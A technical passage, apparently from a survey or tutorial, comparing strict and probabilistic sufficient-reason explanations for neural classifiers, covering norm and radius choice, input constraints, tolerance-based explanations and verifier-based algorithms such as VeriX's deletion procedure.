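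Whether a low failure rate is good enough depends on how often the system runs. If a camera takes 30 images a second and each image is an independent draw with a 1-in-1,024 chance of failure, a failure would occur about every 34 seconds.

The rate also depends on the distribution. If the ten features are neighbouring pixels, a change in lighting may raise or lower all of them together, and the output then changes half the time. Estimating the right distribution requires data, and Wu and colleagues point out that privacy rules may prevent access to the training data. Even with access, the inputs a system receives in use may differ from those it was trained on. A guarantee over every input in the ball doesn't depend on a distribution, which is probably the best argument for requiring one when nobody knows how the inputs will vary.

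The baseline test covers less than sampling does, because it checks only one combination of values. For the ten-feature classifier, it exposes the failure only if all ten baseline values are in the upper half. With a black baseline for images, a pixel that is already black has the same value whether it is fixed or free, so a minimal baseline reason never includes it, even though black pixels can matter. When Wu and colleagues explained a network's classification of a handwritten 2, the explanation included part of the black background, because white pixels there could have turned the digit into a 0 or a 3.

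### Losing sufficiency by adding a feature

Fixing more features never breaks a strict guarantee, but it can break a probabilistic one. For example, suppose a classifier has two binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and returns 1 unless $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. On the input $(1, 1)$, it returns 1. With no features fixed, three of the four possible inputs give 1, so the output stays the same with probability 75%. With $x_1$ fixed at 1, the output depends only on $x_2$, so the probability drops to 50%. If the required probability is 70%, the empty set is sufficient but $\{x_1\}$ is not.

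Both percentages are correct, but they describe different groups of inputs. The 75% covers all inputs, including those with $x_1 = 0$, which the classifier always labels 1. Someone who applied that figure to a case with $x_1 = 1$ would be too confident. Under a strict guarantee, knowing more about a case can never weaken the conclusion.

Minimal sets are also harder to find, because an algorithm that removes one feature at a time can end with a set that is much too large. For example, let two features each take the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let the classifier return 1 if both features are 1 or neither is. For the input $(1, 1)$, the empty set keeps the output in five of nine cases, or 56%. Fixing either feature alone lowers this to 33%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. If the required probability is 50%, an algorithm that starts with both features cannot remove either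 one alone, even though removing both would meet the requirement.

*Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) lists this loss of sufficiency as one of the challenges of probabilistic explanations. Researchers who work on strict explanations have also developed probabilistic ones. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways to find the smallest probabilistic sets for decision trees. It also presents a faster, polynomial-time algorithm whose results are not guaranteed to be minimal, though they usually were in the paper's experiments.

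### VeriX's test of Anchors

Anchors, a probabilistic tool from 2018, divides an image into segments and searches for a few that almost always fix the output when the rest of the image changes. Wu and colleagues tested for exceptions. In one example, the anchor for a "keep right" traffic sign covered part of the sign. When they replaced the background, the network classified the image as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

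They then computed anchors for 100 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 100 images of German traffic signs from GTSRB. They laid each anchor over other images from the same collection and checked whether the network still gave the original output. An anchor passed only if the output stayed the same every time.

| Replacements per anchor | MNIST anchors that passed | GTSRB anchors that passed |
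|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

The results show that most of these anchors are not strictly sufficient. This is consistent with what Anchors offers, since a set that keeps the output 95% of the time would pass ten random replacements only 60% of the time and 100 replacements less than 1% of the time. The anchors that passed all 1,000 replacements did well by this standard, because an anchor that failed more than 0.3% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

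Wu and colleagues list VeriX's own explanations as 100% robust in the same comparison, but the two sets of figures measure different things. VeriX's 100% rests on a proof covering changes of at most 5% per pixel on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB. The anchors were tested by placing them over other images, which can turn a black pixel white. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of VeriX's explanations would pass this test. They might do worse than the anchors, because they contain fewer pixels on average and so leave more of the image free to change. A fair test would either place VeriX's explanations over the same backgrounds or look for counterexamples to the anchors within the same small ball.

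The comparison shows that a user cannot treat an anchor as a guarantee, but not that a robust sufficient reason is more reliable when the background really changes.

### Long explanations and unlikely counterexamples

In his 2024 survey, Marques-Silva concedes that strict explanations can contain far more features than a person can take in, and he describes probabilistic explanations as a remedy. Looking for the smallest set instead of any minimal one may not help much, since Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that it did not make explanations significantly shorter in the available experiments.

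Allowing a small failure rate can make a sufficient reason much shorter. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over 101 yes/no features, all of which are "yes". An unrestricted sufficient reason must fix 51 of them, because if it fixed only 50, the other 51 could all change to "no". If the free features are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no", fixing 16 keeps the output the same about 96% of the time. Fixing 21 keeps it the same about 99% of the time, so the unrestricted sufficient reason needs 30 more features to cover the remaining 1%.

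*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) treats this trade-off as lossy compression, where the aim is to keep as few features as possible while limiting distortion. For yes/no outputs, the distortion is half the probability that the output changes, so limiting it is equivalent to requiring a minimum probability that the output stays the same.

The shorter sets are hard to compute exactly. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied this problem for classifiers with binary features. They proved that deciding whether any set of at most $k$ features reaches the required probability is complete for $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$, a class that combines a search over sets with the counting of inputs. Random sampling can replace the counting if the algorithm only has to distinguish sets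 that reach the probability from sets that fall clearly short of it. The search is still hard, and Wäldchen and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can reasonably approximate the smallest set.

Bassan and colleagues extended the comparison to neural networks with continuous inputs. Finding a smallest baseline reason is NP-complete. The robust version is complete for the harder class $\Sigma_2^P$, and the probabilistic version is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-hard, which is at least as difficult. So in the worst case, accepting a small failure rate does not make the smallest set easier to find. Probabilistic methods do have a practical advantage, because sampling can estimate how often a given set preserves the prediction with little compute, even for a large network. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) also accept a small failure rate, and seek an efficient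 algorithm with proven limits on both the size and the error of its explanations.

Jin and colleagues argue that a strict test also throws away information. They start with an explanation from an existing tool, hide all other features, then reveal up to $r$ of them. The explanation has hard stability if no such addition changes the output. Its stability rate is the share of additions that leave the output unchanged. In one example, a vision model recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the parts of a photograph selected by LIME, a feature-attribution tool. Revealing three more parts changes the output to "coral reef".

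Their experiments divide each image into 196 patches and keep the top 25%, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 529,544 ways to reveal at most three of these. If only one of those combinations changed the output, the explanation would have a stability rate of about 99.9998% but would still fail the strict test at $r = 3$, just as it would if half of them changed the output.

The stability rate can also rank explanation methods. On 2,000 images, Jin and colleagues found higher rates for LIME and SHAP, another attribution tool, than for gradient-based methods. On 10,653 tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart.

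They also compared their rates with strict guarantees from MuS, which averages a classifier's outputs over many randomly masked copies of the input. The MuS guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original. When each feature has a 25% chance of staying visible, the guarantee covers at most two added features, and masking this heavy also reduces accuracy. Sampling gave useful results for much larger additions and required no averaging.

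Much of this weakness arises because MuS relies on a bound on how sharply the averaged classifier's output can change anywhere, which often makes its guarantee for a particular input too conservative. A verifier avoids this problem by checking the original network in the region of interest, but it takes much more computation. Revealing hidden patches is also a different kind of change from moving pixel values within a ball. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how conservative robust sufficient reasons are. Jin and colleagues also draw every combination of patches with equal probability, which may not match the changes a deployed system encounters.

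Another objection to a strict guarantee is that the worst case may never happen. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that their definition treats every combination of feature values as possible, even when some are not. An epsilon-ball excludes distant inputs but still includes unrealistic ones nearby, such as an image in which a hundred unrelated pixels each shift by a precise amount. A network's outputs can be erratic on inputs unlike its training data, and Bassan and colleagues warn that testing with such inputs can give the wrong answer about whether a feature subset is sufficient.

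One remedy is to add constraints that exclude impossible inputs and keep the guarantee strict over the rest. But the guarantee then depends on the constraints being correct. Excluding combinations just because they almost never occur by chance offers little protection if an attacker can choose the input.

### Failure rates in a safety argument

An engineer who has to show that a whole system rarely fails needs failure rates that can be combined across its parts. A strict guarantee rules out failures within one ball while the fixed features keep their values, but turning it into a failure rate requires knowing how often real inputs meet those conditions. A failure rate measured under realistic conditions can be used in the calculation directly, so it may be more useful than a proof about a small region.

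Measurement is also limited, because very low failure rates require huge samples. By the formula above, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. When even rarer failures matter, or the distribution is unknown, a proof has a clear advantage within the region it covers.

That advantage depends on the program that produces the proof. Marques-Silva writes that the guarantees of logic-based explanations only matter if people can check the programs for bugs, and he cites work that found bugs in publicly available programs. An engineer therefore has to allow for some chance that a "guaranteed" explanation is wrong, and can't determine that chance from the proof.

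## How should the norm and the radius be chosen, and what does a ball leave out?

For a linear classifier, one formula shows how the norm and the radius decide which features are sufficient. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and returns "yes" if this score is above zero. Suppose the input $\mathbf{x}$ gets a "yes" with the score

$$m = \sum_i w_i x_i + b > 0$$

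$m$ is the margin. If the free features change by $\mathbf{d}$, the score changes by $\sum_{i \in \bar A} w_i d_i$. The fixed features are sufficient if no allowed change lowers the score by $m$ or more.

The largest possible drop depends on the norm. Under $l_\infty$, every free feature can move by the full $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction, so the drop is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the free weights' absolute values. Under $l_1$, the free features share a total change of $\epsilon$, and the worst choice spends all of it on the feature with the largest weight. Under $l_2$, the worst change is proportional to the weights, and the drop is $\epsilon$ times their Euclidean length. Hölder's inequality covers all these cases. The fixed features are sufficient exactly when

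$$\epsilon \, \|\mathbf{w}_{\bar A}\|_q < m, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

The norm with index $q$ is the dual of the one that defines the ball. $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ are duals of each other, and $l_2$ is its own dual.

With weights $(5, 3, 1, 1)$, a margin of 2.2 and a radius of 0.5, fixing only $x_1$ is not enough under $l_\infty$, because the free weights add up to 5 and the score can drop by 2.5, more than the margin. Fixing $x_1$ and any one other feature is enough, so there are three minimal reasons with two features each. Under $l_2$, fixing $x_1$ alone is enough, because the free weights have length $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.32$ and the score can drop by only 1.66. If there is no ball and the features can be any real numbers, changing any one feature can change the output, so all four must stay fixed.

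Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the limiting radius of each set.

| Fixed features | Limit under $l_1$ | Limit under $l_2$ | Limit under $l_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| $x_1$ | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| $x_1$, $x_3$ | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 2.20 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The limits are lowest under $l_\infty$ because, at the same radius, the $l_\infty$ ball contains the $l_2$ ball, which contains the $l_1$ ball. The difference in size grows with the number of features, so a radius is hard to interpret without its norm. In an image of 784 pixels, an $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05 contains points up to an $l_2$ distance of $0.05 \times \sqrt{784} = 1.4$ from its center, because every pixel can change at once.

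The two balls still differ after the radius is converted. An $l_2$ ball of radius 1.4 contains the whole $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05, but it also contains images in which one pixel turns from black to white. Suppose all 784 weights are 0.1 and the margin is 2. The $l_\infty$ ball allows at most 399 free pixels, so an explanation needs at least 385 pixels. The larger $l_2$ ball allows only 204 free pixels, so an explanation needs at least 580.

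The norm should match the disturbance the guarantee is meant to cover. The $l_\infty$ norm suits small errors that affect every pixel, but a small $l_\infty$ ball excludes a single dead pixel. The $l_0$ norm counts changed features, so it suits severe damage to a few pixels but excludes slight noise across the whole image.

Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so the formula also applies to them while the ball stays within one linear piece. The weights are then the slopes of the difference between the predicted class's score and another class's score, and the condition must hold for every other class. Larger balls cross into other pieces, and then only a verifier can determine whether the feature subset fixes the output.

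### How researchers set the radius

Wu and colleagues say that choosing the radius is non-trivial and leave it to the user. To help, they map one handwritten 0, showing which pixels become free as the radius falls from 100% of the brightness range to 10% and then 5%. Pixels that are free at 100% hardly matter to the classification. Those still fixed at 5% are the most sensitive and roughly trace the digit. At 1%, every pixel is free, so the explanation is empty.

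Such a map may be inconsistent if each radius is run separately. Suppose a program goes through the four features of the linear classifier in order and frees each one if it can. At $l_\infty$ radius 0.5, it frees $x_2$ and $x_3$. At 0.4, it frees $x_1$, which uses up so much of the margin that the other three must stay fixed. The smaller radius therefore produces the longer explanation, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ seem to have become more important. To avoid this, the program must keep free every feature it freed at the larger radius and only look for more to free.

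Wu and colleagues use a radius of 0.5% for traffic signs, which is little more than one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Their guarantee therefore covers only changes too small for anyone to see.

Bassan and colleagues used an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.12 to train networks that produce their own explanations. They used the same value for handwritten digits, small photographs and the larger photographs of ImageNet. They wanted changes large enough to make training challenging, but not so large that the images became unlike the data. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a training setting, but they do not connect the radius to any disturbance that would occur in a camera's images.

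Falconmore's doctoral thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety* (2022), develops La Malfa and colleagues' method for text. Falconmore describes the same trade-off between empty explanations and ones that contain the whole input, and searches for a radius that suits each situation.

An explanation can also be uninformative without being empty. At radius 0.05, Falconmore found nine one-word explanations for the positive review "it is a satisfying summer blockbuster and worth a look". Fixing "satisfying" keeps the output the same, but so does fixing "it", "is" or "and". The output can change only if all nine of these words move at once, so choosing any one of them is almost arbitrary. Across the test texts, the average number of equally short explanations fell from about 33 at radius 0.01 to 13 at 0.1. But a radius that works for one text can be useless for another.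 At 0.1, La Malfa and colleagues found a review for which every word had to stay fixed.

Searching for a radius that gives a readable explanation is fine for studying a model, but it weakens a safety claim, where the radius should depend on the disturbances the system will face. If engineers know that a sensor's error never exceeds 2% of its range, they can set the radius at 2% and accept an empty explanation, which means that no error within that radius changes the output. If they don't know the error, they can pick a feature set and report its limiting radius, up to which the set still fixes the output. A verifier can narrow down the limit by testing one radius after another, and readers can then judge whether it is large enough.

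### Features with different units

Pixels share a scale, but a loan application may combine age in years with income in dollars. Suppose a linear classifier gives age a weight of 0.1 per year and income a weight of 0.2 per thousand dollars, and the margin is 1.5. At $l_\infty$ radius 10, with income in dollars, age can move by ten years and income by ten dollars. The score drops by at most 1.002, so no feature needs to be fixed. If income is measured in thousands of dollars instead, the same radius lets it move by 10,000 dollars, and the explanation becomes {income}, even though the classifier and the applicant are the same.

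A separate radius $\epsilon_i$ for each feature solves this problem:

$$|z_i - x_i| \le \epsilon_i \quad \text{for every free feature } i$$

*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous paper under review, scales every feature to $[0, 1]$ and allows a separate tolerance $\epsilon_i$ for each. This is the same as dividing each feature by its $\epsilon_i$ and using an $l_\infty$ ball of radius 1.

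Scaling the features does not by itself settle the choice of radius. If incomes in the data range from zero to 200,000 dollars and are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.05 means 10,000 dollars. Adding one applicant with an income of a million dollars would raise this to 50,000 dollars for everyone. Dividing by the standard deviation instead is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but a feature's spread across the population is still little guide to how wrong one measurement can be.

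Categorical features need their own rule, such as letting them take any value while the numerical features stay within a ball. Programs often represent a category such as blood group by one yes/no feature per option, so changing the category moves the input an $l_\infty$ distance of 1. A ball with a smaller radius contains no valid input with another category. The category then never needs to be fixed, and a minimal explanation leaves it out even if the model depends on it heavily. Anyone who uses such explanations to look for bias would therefore miss a dependence on gender.

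### Boxes around the nearest words

Distance is harder still to interpret for word vectors, where a radius of 0.05 has no everyday meaning. La Malfa and colleagues therefore used boxes in most of their experiments. For each left-out word, they take its $k$ nearest words and draw the smallest box that contains all their vectors. If $\mathbf{v}^1, \ldots, \mathbf{v}^k$ are these vectors, coordinate $j$ of the left-out word can take any value from

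$$\min_l v^l_j \quad \text{to} \quad \max_l v^l_j$$

The explanation then guarantees the output for every text made by replacing left-out words with any of their $k$ neighbours. With ten left-out words and $k = 15$, a single proof covers about 577 billion such texts.

La Malfa and colleagues preferred boxes because $k$ was easier to interpret and tune than $\epsilon$, and because verification was faster. Falconmore reports that some searches with balls had not finished after 24 hours. A box is also sized for each word so that it always reaches the $k$ nearest words, whereas a ball of fixed size may contain many words in a crowded part of the space and none in a sparse part.

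Falconmore points out that a ball includes vectors that match no word, but so does a box. If one neighbour has the highest value on one coordinate and a second neighbour has the highest on another, the box contains a corner that combines both values, even if no word lies near it. A word may have to stay in the explanation only because of such a point.

This could help explain a result from La Malfa and colleagues, who tested explanations from Anchors, the probabilistic tool, on short film reviews. When a language model replaced the words outside an explanation, the output stayed the same 99.6% of the time on average. Only 12.5% of the explanations passed the strict test with boxes of 15 neighbours, although they describe these boxes as small compared with the range of replacements the language model could produce. Some failures may involve real words that the language model rarely chose,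 and others may involve vectors that match no word. The percentages don't show how many failures were of each kind.

La Malfa and colleagues trained their word vectors on the sentiment task, which moves words with the same sentiment closer together. The nearest neighbours of a positive word are therefore likely to be other positive words, which makes the output easier to preserve. A large $k$ brings in more varied words, but not always sensible replacements. In one example, they used 375 neighbours to show that a film review's classification depended on people's names, but few words have that many plausible substitutes.

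### Inputs that could never occur

A small ball around an adult patient's record excludes distant impossible inputs, such as a six-year-old with three pregnancies, that an unrestricted test would allow. It still includes impossible inputs close to the original. Suppose a medical classifier uses height, weight and body mass index. The index is weight divided by the square of height, so it cannot change while height and weight stay the same, but every ball contains inputs in which it does, however small the radius.

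Wu and colleagues suggest that an appropriate radius can keep the verifier's counterexamples within the data distribution. The body-mass example shows that this cannot work for every dataset, because a smaller ball still contains impossible inputs, though they are closer to the original.

Constraints are more direct, because they let the test skip inputs that break a known rule. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) describes a classifier that decides whether to interview a student based on which of the courses L, K, P and A they took. For a student who took only P and A, the only reason without constraints is that they took P and A but not L. The university does not allow students to take A without P, so under this constraint the reason only needs to mention that the student took A but not L. The paper proves that every reason found without constraints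 contains a reason under the constraints, often a shorter one.

Constraints have the opposite effect on contrastive explanations, making them longer. Without constraints, changing P alone is enough to change the decision. But the rules forbid taking A without P and require every student to take P or L, so a student who drops P must also drop A and take L. In experiments, *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) found that background knowledge substantially shortened sufficient reasons and lengthened contrastive explanations. The longer contrastive explanations were more useful because they did not depend on impossible inputs.

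Nobody can write down rules that separate realistic photographs from unrealistic ones. A learned detector could instead flag inputs unlike the training data, so that only the inputs it accepts count as counterexamples. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies classifiers paired with such a detector and proves that the complexity of the distribution can strongly affect how hard explanations are to compute.

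A decision tree is easy to explain because a program can check its branches one by one. But if the detector is a neural network, the program must also determine whether a branch contains any input that the detector accepts, which can be as hard as verifying the network. The guarantee would also depend on the detector, because a realistic counterexample that the detector wrongly rejects would no longer count.

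### Realistic changes that fall outside the ball

A small ball also excludes many common changes. Suppose an image contains a vertical white line, 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, on a black background. If the camera moves and the line shifts sideways by one pixel, 20 pixels turn from white to black and 20 from black to white. The $l_\infty$ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the $l_2$ distance is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. Every point in an $l_\infty$ ball of radius 0.05 is within an $l_2$ distance of 1.4 from the original, so the shifted image is far outside the ball.

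Rotation has a similar effect, and a sticker on a traffic sign can change a few dozen pixels completely. Enlarging the ball until it includes these images doesn't help much. An $l_2$ ball of radius 6.4 contains the shifted line, but it also contains every image in which any 40 pixels flip between black and white. Those flips are enough to redraw parts of a digit, so a sufficient reason might have to fix almost every pixel.

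Bassan and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits show that pixels that almost always fix a network's output inside a small ball can fail to fix it under a larger change. They trained a network to choose pixels that would keep its output the same across the ball of radius 0.12, and tested those pixels with attacks instead of proofs. The output stayed the same 99.3% of the time under the attacks, but only 11.8% of the time when they replaced all the other pixels with black, which is close to chance with ten possible digits. Replacing those pixels with black is an extreme change that the network had not trained on, so the result doesn't predict what a realistic change would do.

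Weather seems easier to cover because a slight change in light may alter each pixel only a little, but it alters the fixed pixels as well as the free ones. Wu and colleagues study a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They write that their 5% radius suggests the estimate will stay acceptable under modest changes, such as differences in brightness due to weather. Their guarantee doesn't cover those differences, because it lets only the free pixels change.

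A non-empty explanation even counts against the claim about weather. If a minimal explanation contains at least one pixel, the empty set is not sufficient, so some change of at most 5% per pixel pushes the estimate outside the accepted range. That change need not be a uniform shift in brightness, but the explanation does not rule one out. To support the claim, Wu and colleagues would have to verify brightness changes across the whole image.

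### Noise in the fixed features

A robust sufficient reason holds the fixed features at their exact values, but sensors are never that precise. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* gives the example of a patient with a measured blood pressure of 140.0 mmHg. If the true value is 140.1, an explanation that includes blood pressure offers no guarantee, even though the difference is only measurement error.

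The paper's answer is to give each feature in the explanation a tolerance $\delta_i$. A set $A$ is a $\delta$-robust explanation if no smaller subset would do and

$$\forall \mathbf{z}: \quad \left(|z_i - x_i| \le \delta_i \ \text{for every } i \in A\right) \;\rightarrow\; f(\mathbf{z}) = f(\mathbf{x})$$

This lets the features in the set move a little and the others take any value. The explanation then tolerates noise in the set's own features, where it matters most, but the test again includes the unrealistic inputs that the unrestricted test allowed.

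A $\delta$-robust explanation may also not exist. Even if it includes every feature, they can all still move within their tolerances, so the classifier must be locally robust for those tolerances. Suppose every feature's tolerance equals the radius of the $l_\infty$ ball used for the robust sufficient reason. If the classifier is locally robust at that radius, a $\delta$-robust explanation exists, but the minimal robust sufficient reason is empty. If it is not, the robust sufficient reason contains at least one feature, but no $\delta$-robust explanation exists to replace it.

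The features of a $\delta$-robust explanation are always sufficient without the tolerance, but they may not be minimal. The paper also states that they always form an ordinary unrestricted explanation, which is true only when they are minimal. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights $(5, 3, 1, 1)$ and margin 2.2, and all four features equal 1 and can range from 0 to 1. With no tolerance, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is sufficient, because $x_3$ and $x_4$ can lower the score by at most 2. With a tolerance of 0.05, noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ can lower it by another 0.4, so the explanation needs a third feature that the ordinary explanation doesn't.

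To compute a $\delta$-robust explanation, a program first uses a verifier to check whether the output stays the same when every feature moves within its tolerance. If the output can change, the program stops. Otherwise, the program lets one feature at a time take any value, and leaves it free if the output still can't change. The experiments used small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, on five standard datasets with 100 inputs per dataset.

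Many inputs had no explanation, which is a real limitation. Fewer than half the inputs had one at a tolerance of 0.03 on a dataset of leaf measurements, and at 0.04 on a dataset of glass samples. Only the wine dataset still had explanations for at least half its inputs at 0.09, the largest tolerance reported.

The paper compares $\delta$-robust explanations with inflated explanations, an earlier method that starts from an ordinary explanation and widens the allowed range of each of its features in turn, as far as possible without changing the classifier's output. The $\delta$-robust explanations reached up to 20–50% of the inflated ones' coverage and took 4 to 30 times less computing time. Inflation can also leave the last features with no tolerance. In one glass sample, potassium had to keep its exact value, whereas the $\delta$-robust explanation gave every feature a tolerance of 0.09.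 The paper reports 43% coverage for this example, which cannot be a ratio of volumes because the inflated region has no width along the potassium axis and therefore no volume.

### Explaining a group of inputs

Tolerances also offer a way to explain several similar inputs together. The method averages a group of inputs that share a class and checks that the classifier assigns the average to that class too. It then computes a $\delta$-robust explanation for the average, with each feature's tolerance set to $\delta$ times its standard deviation within the group.

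In the experiments, these explanations were not formally valid for every member of the group because the tolerances were small, at most 0.18 standard deviations in the main comparison. If a feature is normally distributed, only about 14% of the group lies that close to the average. If the explanation uses three such features and they are independent, only about 0.3% of the group is that close on all three.

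The paper therefore tests the weaker claim that group explanations identify the features that matter for the individual members. It scores each feature by how often it appears in an input's minimal explanations, giving more weight to short ones, and compares the resulting rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Group explanation, no tolerance | Group explanation, $\delta = 0.18$ |
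|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Glass | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Leaf | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Parkinson's | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Wine | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Synthetic | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Group explanations agree with the individual rankings better than LIME and SHAP do, but the comparison favours group explanations because the reference scores come from the same kind of explanation. The tolerance makes no consistent difference. Most of the agreement seems to come from explaining the average input, which needs no tolerance.

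### Using two radii

For groups that are too varied, the paper suggests limiting the free features to a ball as well. This would also answer the objection about noise in a single input. The free features could move by up to $\epsilon$ and the nominally fixed ones by a smaller amount $\delta$. Under $l_\infty$ the region is still a box, so existing verifiers can check it. For a linear classifier, the condition becomes

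$$\epsilon \sum_{i \in \bar A} |w_i| + \delta \sum_{i \in A} |w_i| < m$$

The weights $(5, 3, 1, 1)$ gave three minimal robust sufficient reasons at $\epsilon = 0.5$, and the original definition does not rank them. With the second radius, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ tolerates noise of up to 0.15 in its own features, while $\{x_1, x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_4\}$ tolerate only about 0.03. If the measurements can be off by 0.1, only $\{x_1, x_2\}$ still guarantees the output.

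## How is a robust sufficient reason computed?

The basic step is to check whether one given set of features is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues write this as a question about the outputs a network can reach. Let $A$ be the set of fixed features, $c$ the class of the original input $\mathbf{x}$, and $s_j(\mathbf{z})$ the score that the network gives class $j$ on an input $\mathbf{z}$. For an $l_\infty$ ball, the question is whether some $\mathbf{z}$ satisfies

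$$z_i = x_i \ \text{ for } i \in A, \qquad x_i - \epsilon \le z_i \le x_i + \epsilon \ \text{ for } i \notin A, \qquad s_j(\mathbf{z}) > s_c(\mathbf{z}) \ \text{ for some } j \ne c$$

If no such $\mathbf{z}$ exists, $A$ is sufficient. A robustness verifier that accepts a separate range for each feature can answer this query by restricting each fixed feature to a single value. The last condition allows any other class, so a network with ten classes needs nine comparisons.

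Huang and Marques-Silva require the robustness tool to let users fix features, report only real adversarial examples, and report one whenever one exists. The last requirement makes a verifier sound, so an attack that finds no adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

### How a verifier answers the query

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with two inputs and two such units, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. The score of the predicted class exceeds the score of the only other class by

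$$m = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

At the input $(1, 1)$, both units output zero and the margin $m$ is 1.5. If both features are free and $\epsilon$ is 0.6, the verifier must show that $m$ stays above zero.

It starts with bound propagation. Each input lies between 0.4 and 1.6, so the difference between them lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and each unit outputs between 0 and 1.2. The margin is therefore at least $1.5 - 1.2 - 1.2 = -0.9$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the margin stays positive, because it allows both units to reach 1.2 at once, which would require $x_1$ to exceed $x_2$ and $x_2$ to exceed $x_1$.

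A tighter method, which *FAME* uses, bounds each unit by a linear function of the inputs instead of a single number. Over the range from −1.2 to 1.2, a straight line with slope 0.5 lies on or above the ReLU function, which gives

$$h_1 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.6, \qquad h_2 \le 0.5(x_2 - x_1) + 0.6$$

When we add the two bounds, the inputs cancel and $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 1.2. The margin is then at least 0.3, so the output cannot change. In deeper networks, the gaps between the straight lines and the units' actual outputs add up from layer to layer, so linear bounds can be inconclusive too.

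The verifier then uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases. In the example, one case is $x_1 \ge x_2$. The first unit then outputs $x_1 - x_2$ and the second outputs zero, so the margin is at least $1.5 - 1.2 = 0.3$. The case $x_1 < x_2$ works the same way, and the two cases cover every allowed input.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes the general procedure as a loop over a list of unresolved cases. For each case, the verifier first searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that case is finished. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU unit and splits the case into two, according to whether the unit's input is negative. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved that the set is sufficient.

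The splitting eventually ends, because once a case fixes every unit as on or off, the network is linear within it and linear programming gives an exact answer. But a network with 300 ReLU units has up to $2^{300}$ such cases, about $10^{90}$, so verification is practical only if the bounds settle most of them before every unit is fixed.

### Removing features one at a time

The simplest way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm, which Wu and colleagues adapted from a 1991 method for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints in linear programs.

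1. Record the class of the input, and start with an empty set $B$ of free features and an empty explanation $A$.
2. Take the next feature $i$ in some chosen order.
3. Ask the verifier whether the output can change when the features in $B$ and feature $i$ move within the ball and all others stay fixed.
4. If the verifier proves that it cannot, add $i$ to $B$.
5. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add $i$ to $A$ and store the counterexample.
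6. Return to step 2 until no features are left, then output $A$.

The proof that $A$ is sufficient uses an invariant. After every step, moving only the features in $B$ within the ball cannot change the output. This holds at the start because $B$ is empty. Step 4 enlarges $B$ only after proving that the invariant will still hold, and step 5 leaves $B$ unchanged. At the end, $A$ contains every feature outside $B$, so fixing the features in $A$ guarantees the output.

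$A$ is also minimal. For each feature $i$ that the algorithm kept, the verifier found a counterexample that changed only $i$ and features already in $B$. Since $B$ never shrinks, those features are still free at the end. Freeing $i$ as well would allow the same counterexample, so the guarantee would fail. The algorithm therefore needs only one pass over the features.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an input of nine features, tested in order from 1 to 9.

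| Feature tested | Features allowed to move | Verifier's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | proof | free |
| 2 | 1, 2 | proof | free |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | proof | free |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | counterexample | keep |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | counterexample | keep |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | proof | free |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | proof | free |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | counterexample | keep |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | proof | free |

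The explanation is $\{4, 5, 8\}$, and the run also produces a counterexample for each of these features without extra computation. The counterexample for feature 4 must change that feature, because the verifier had already proved that features 1 to 3 alone cannot change the output, and it leaves features 5 and 8 unchanged. In general, each stored counterexample changes exactly one feature of the explanation and may also change some free features.

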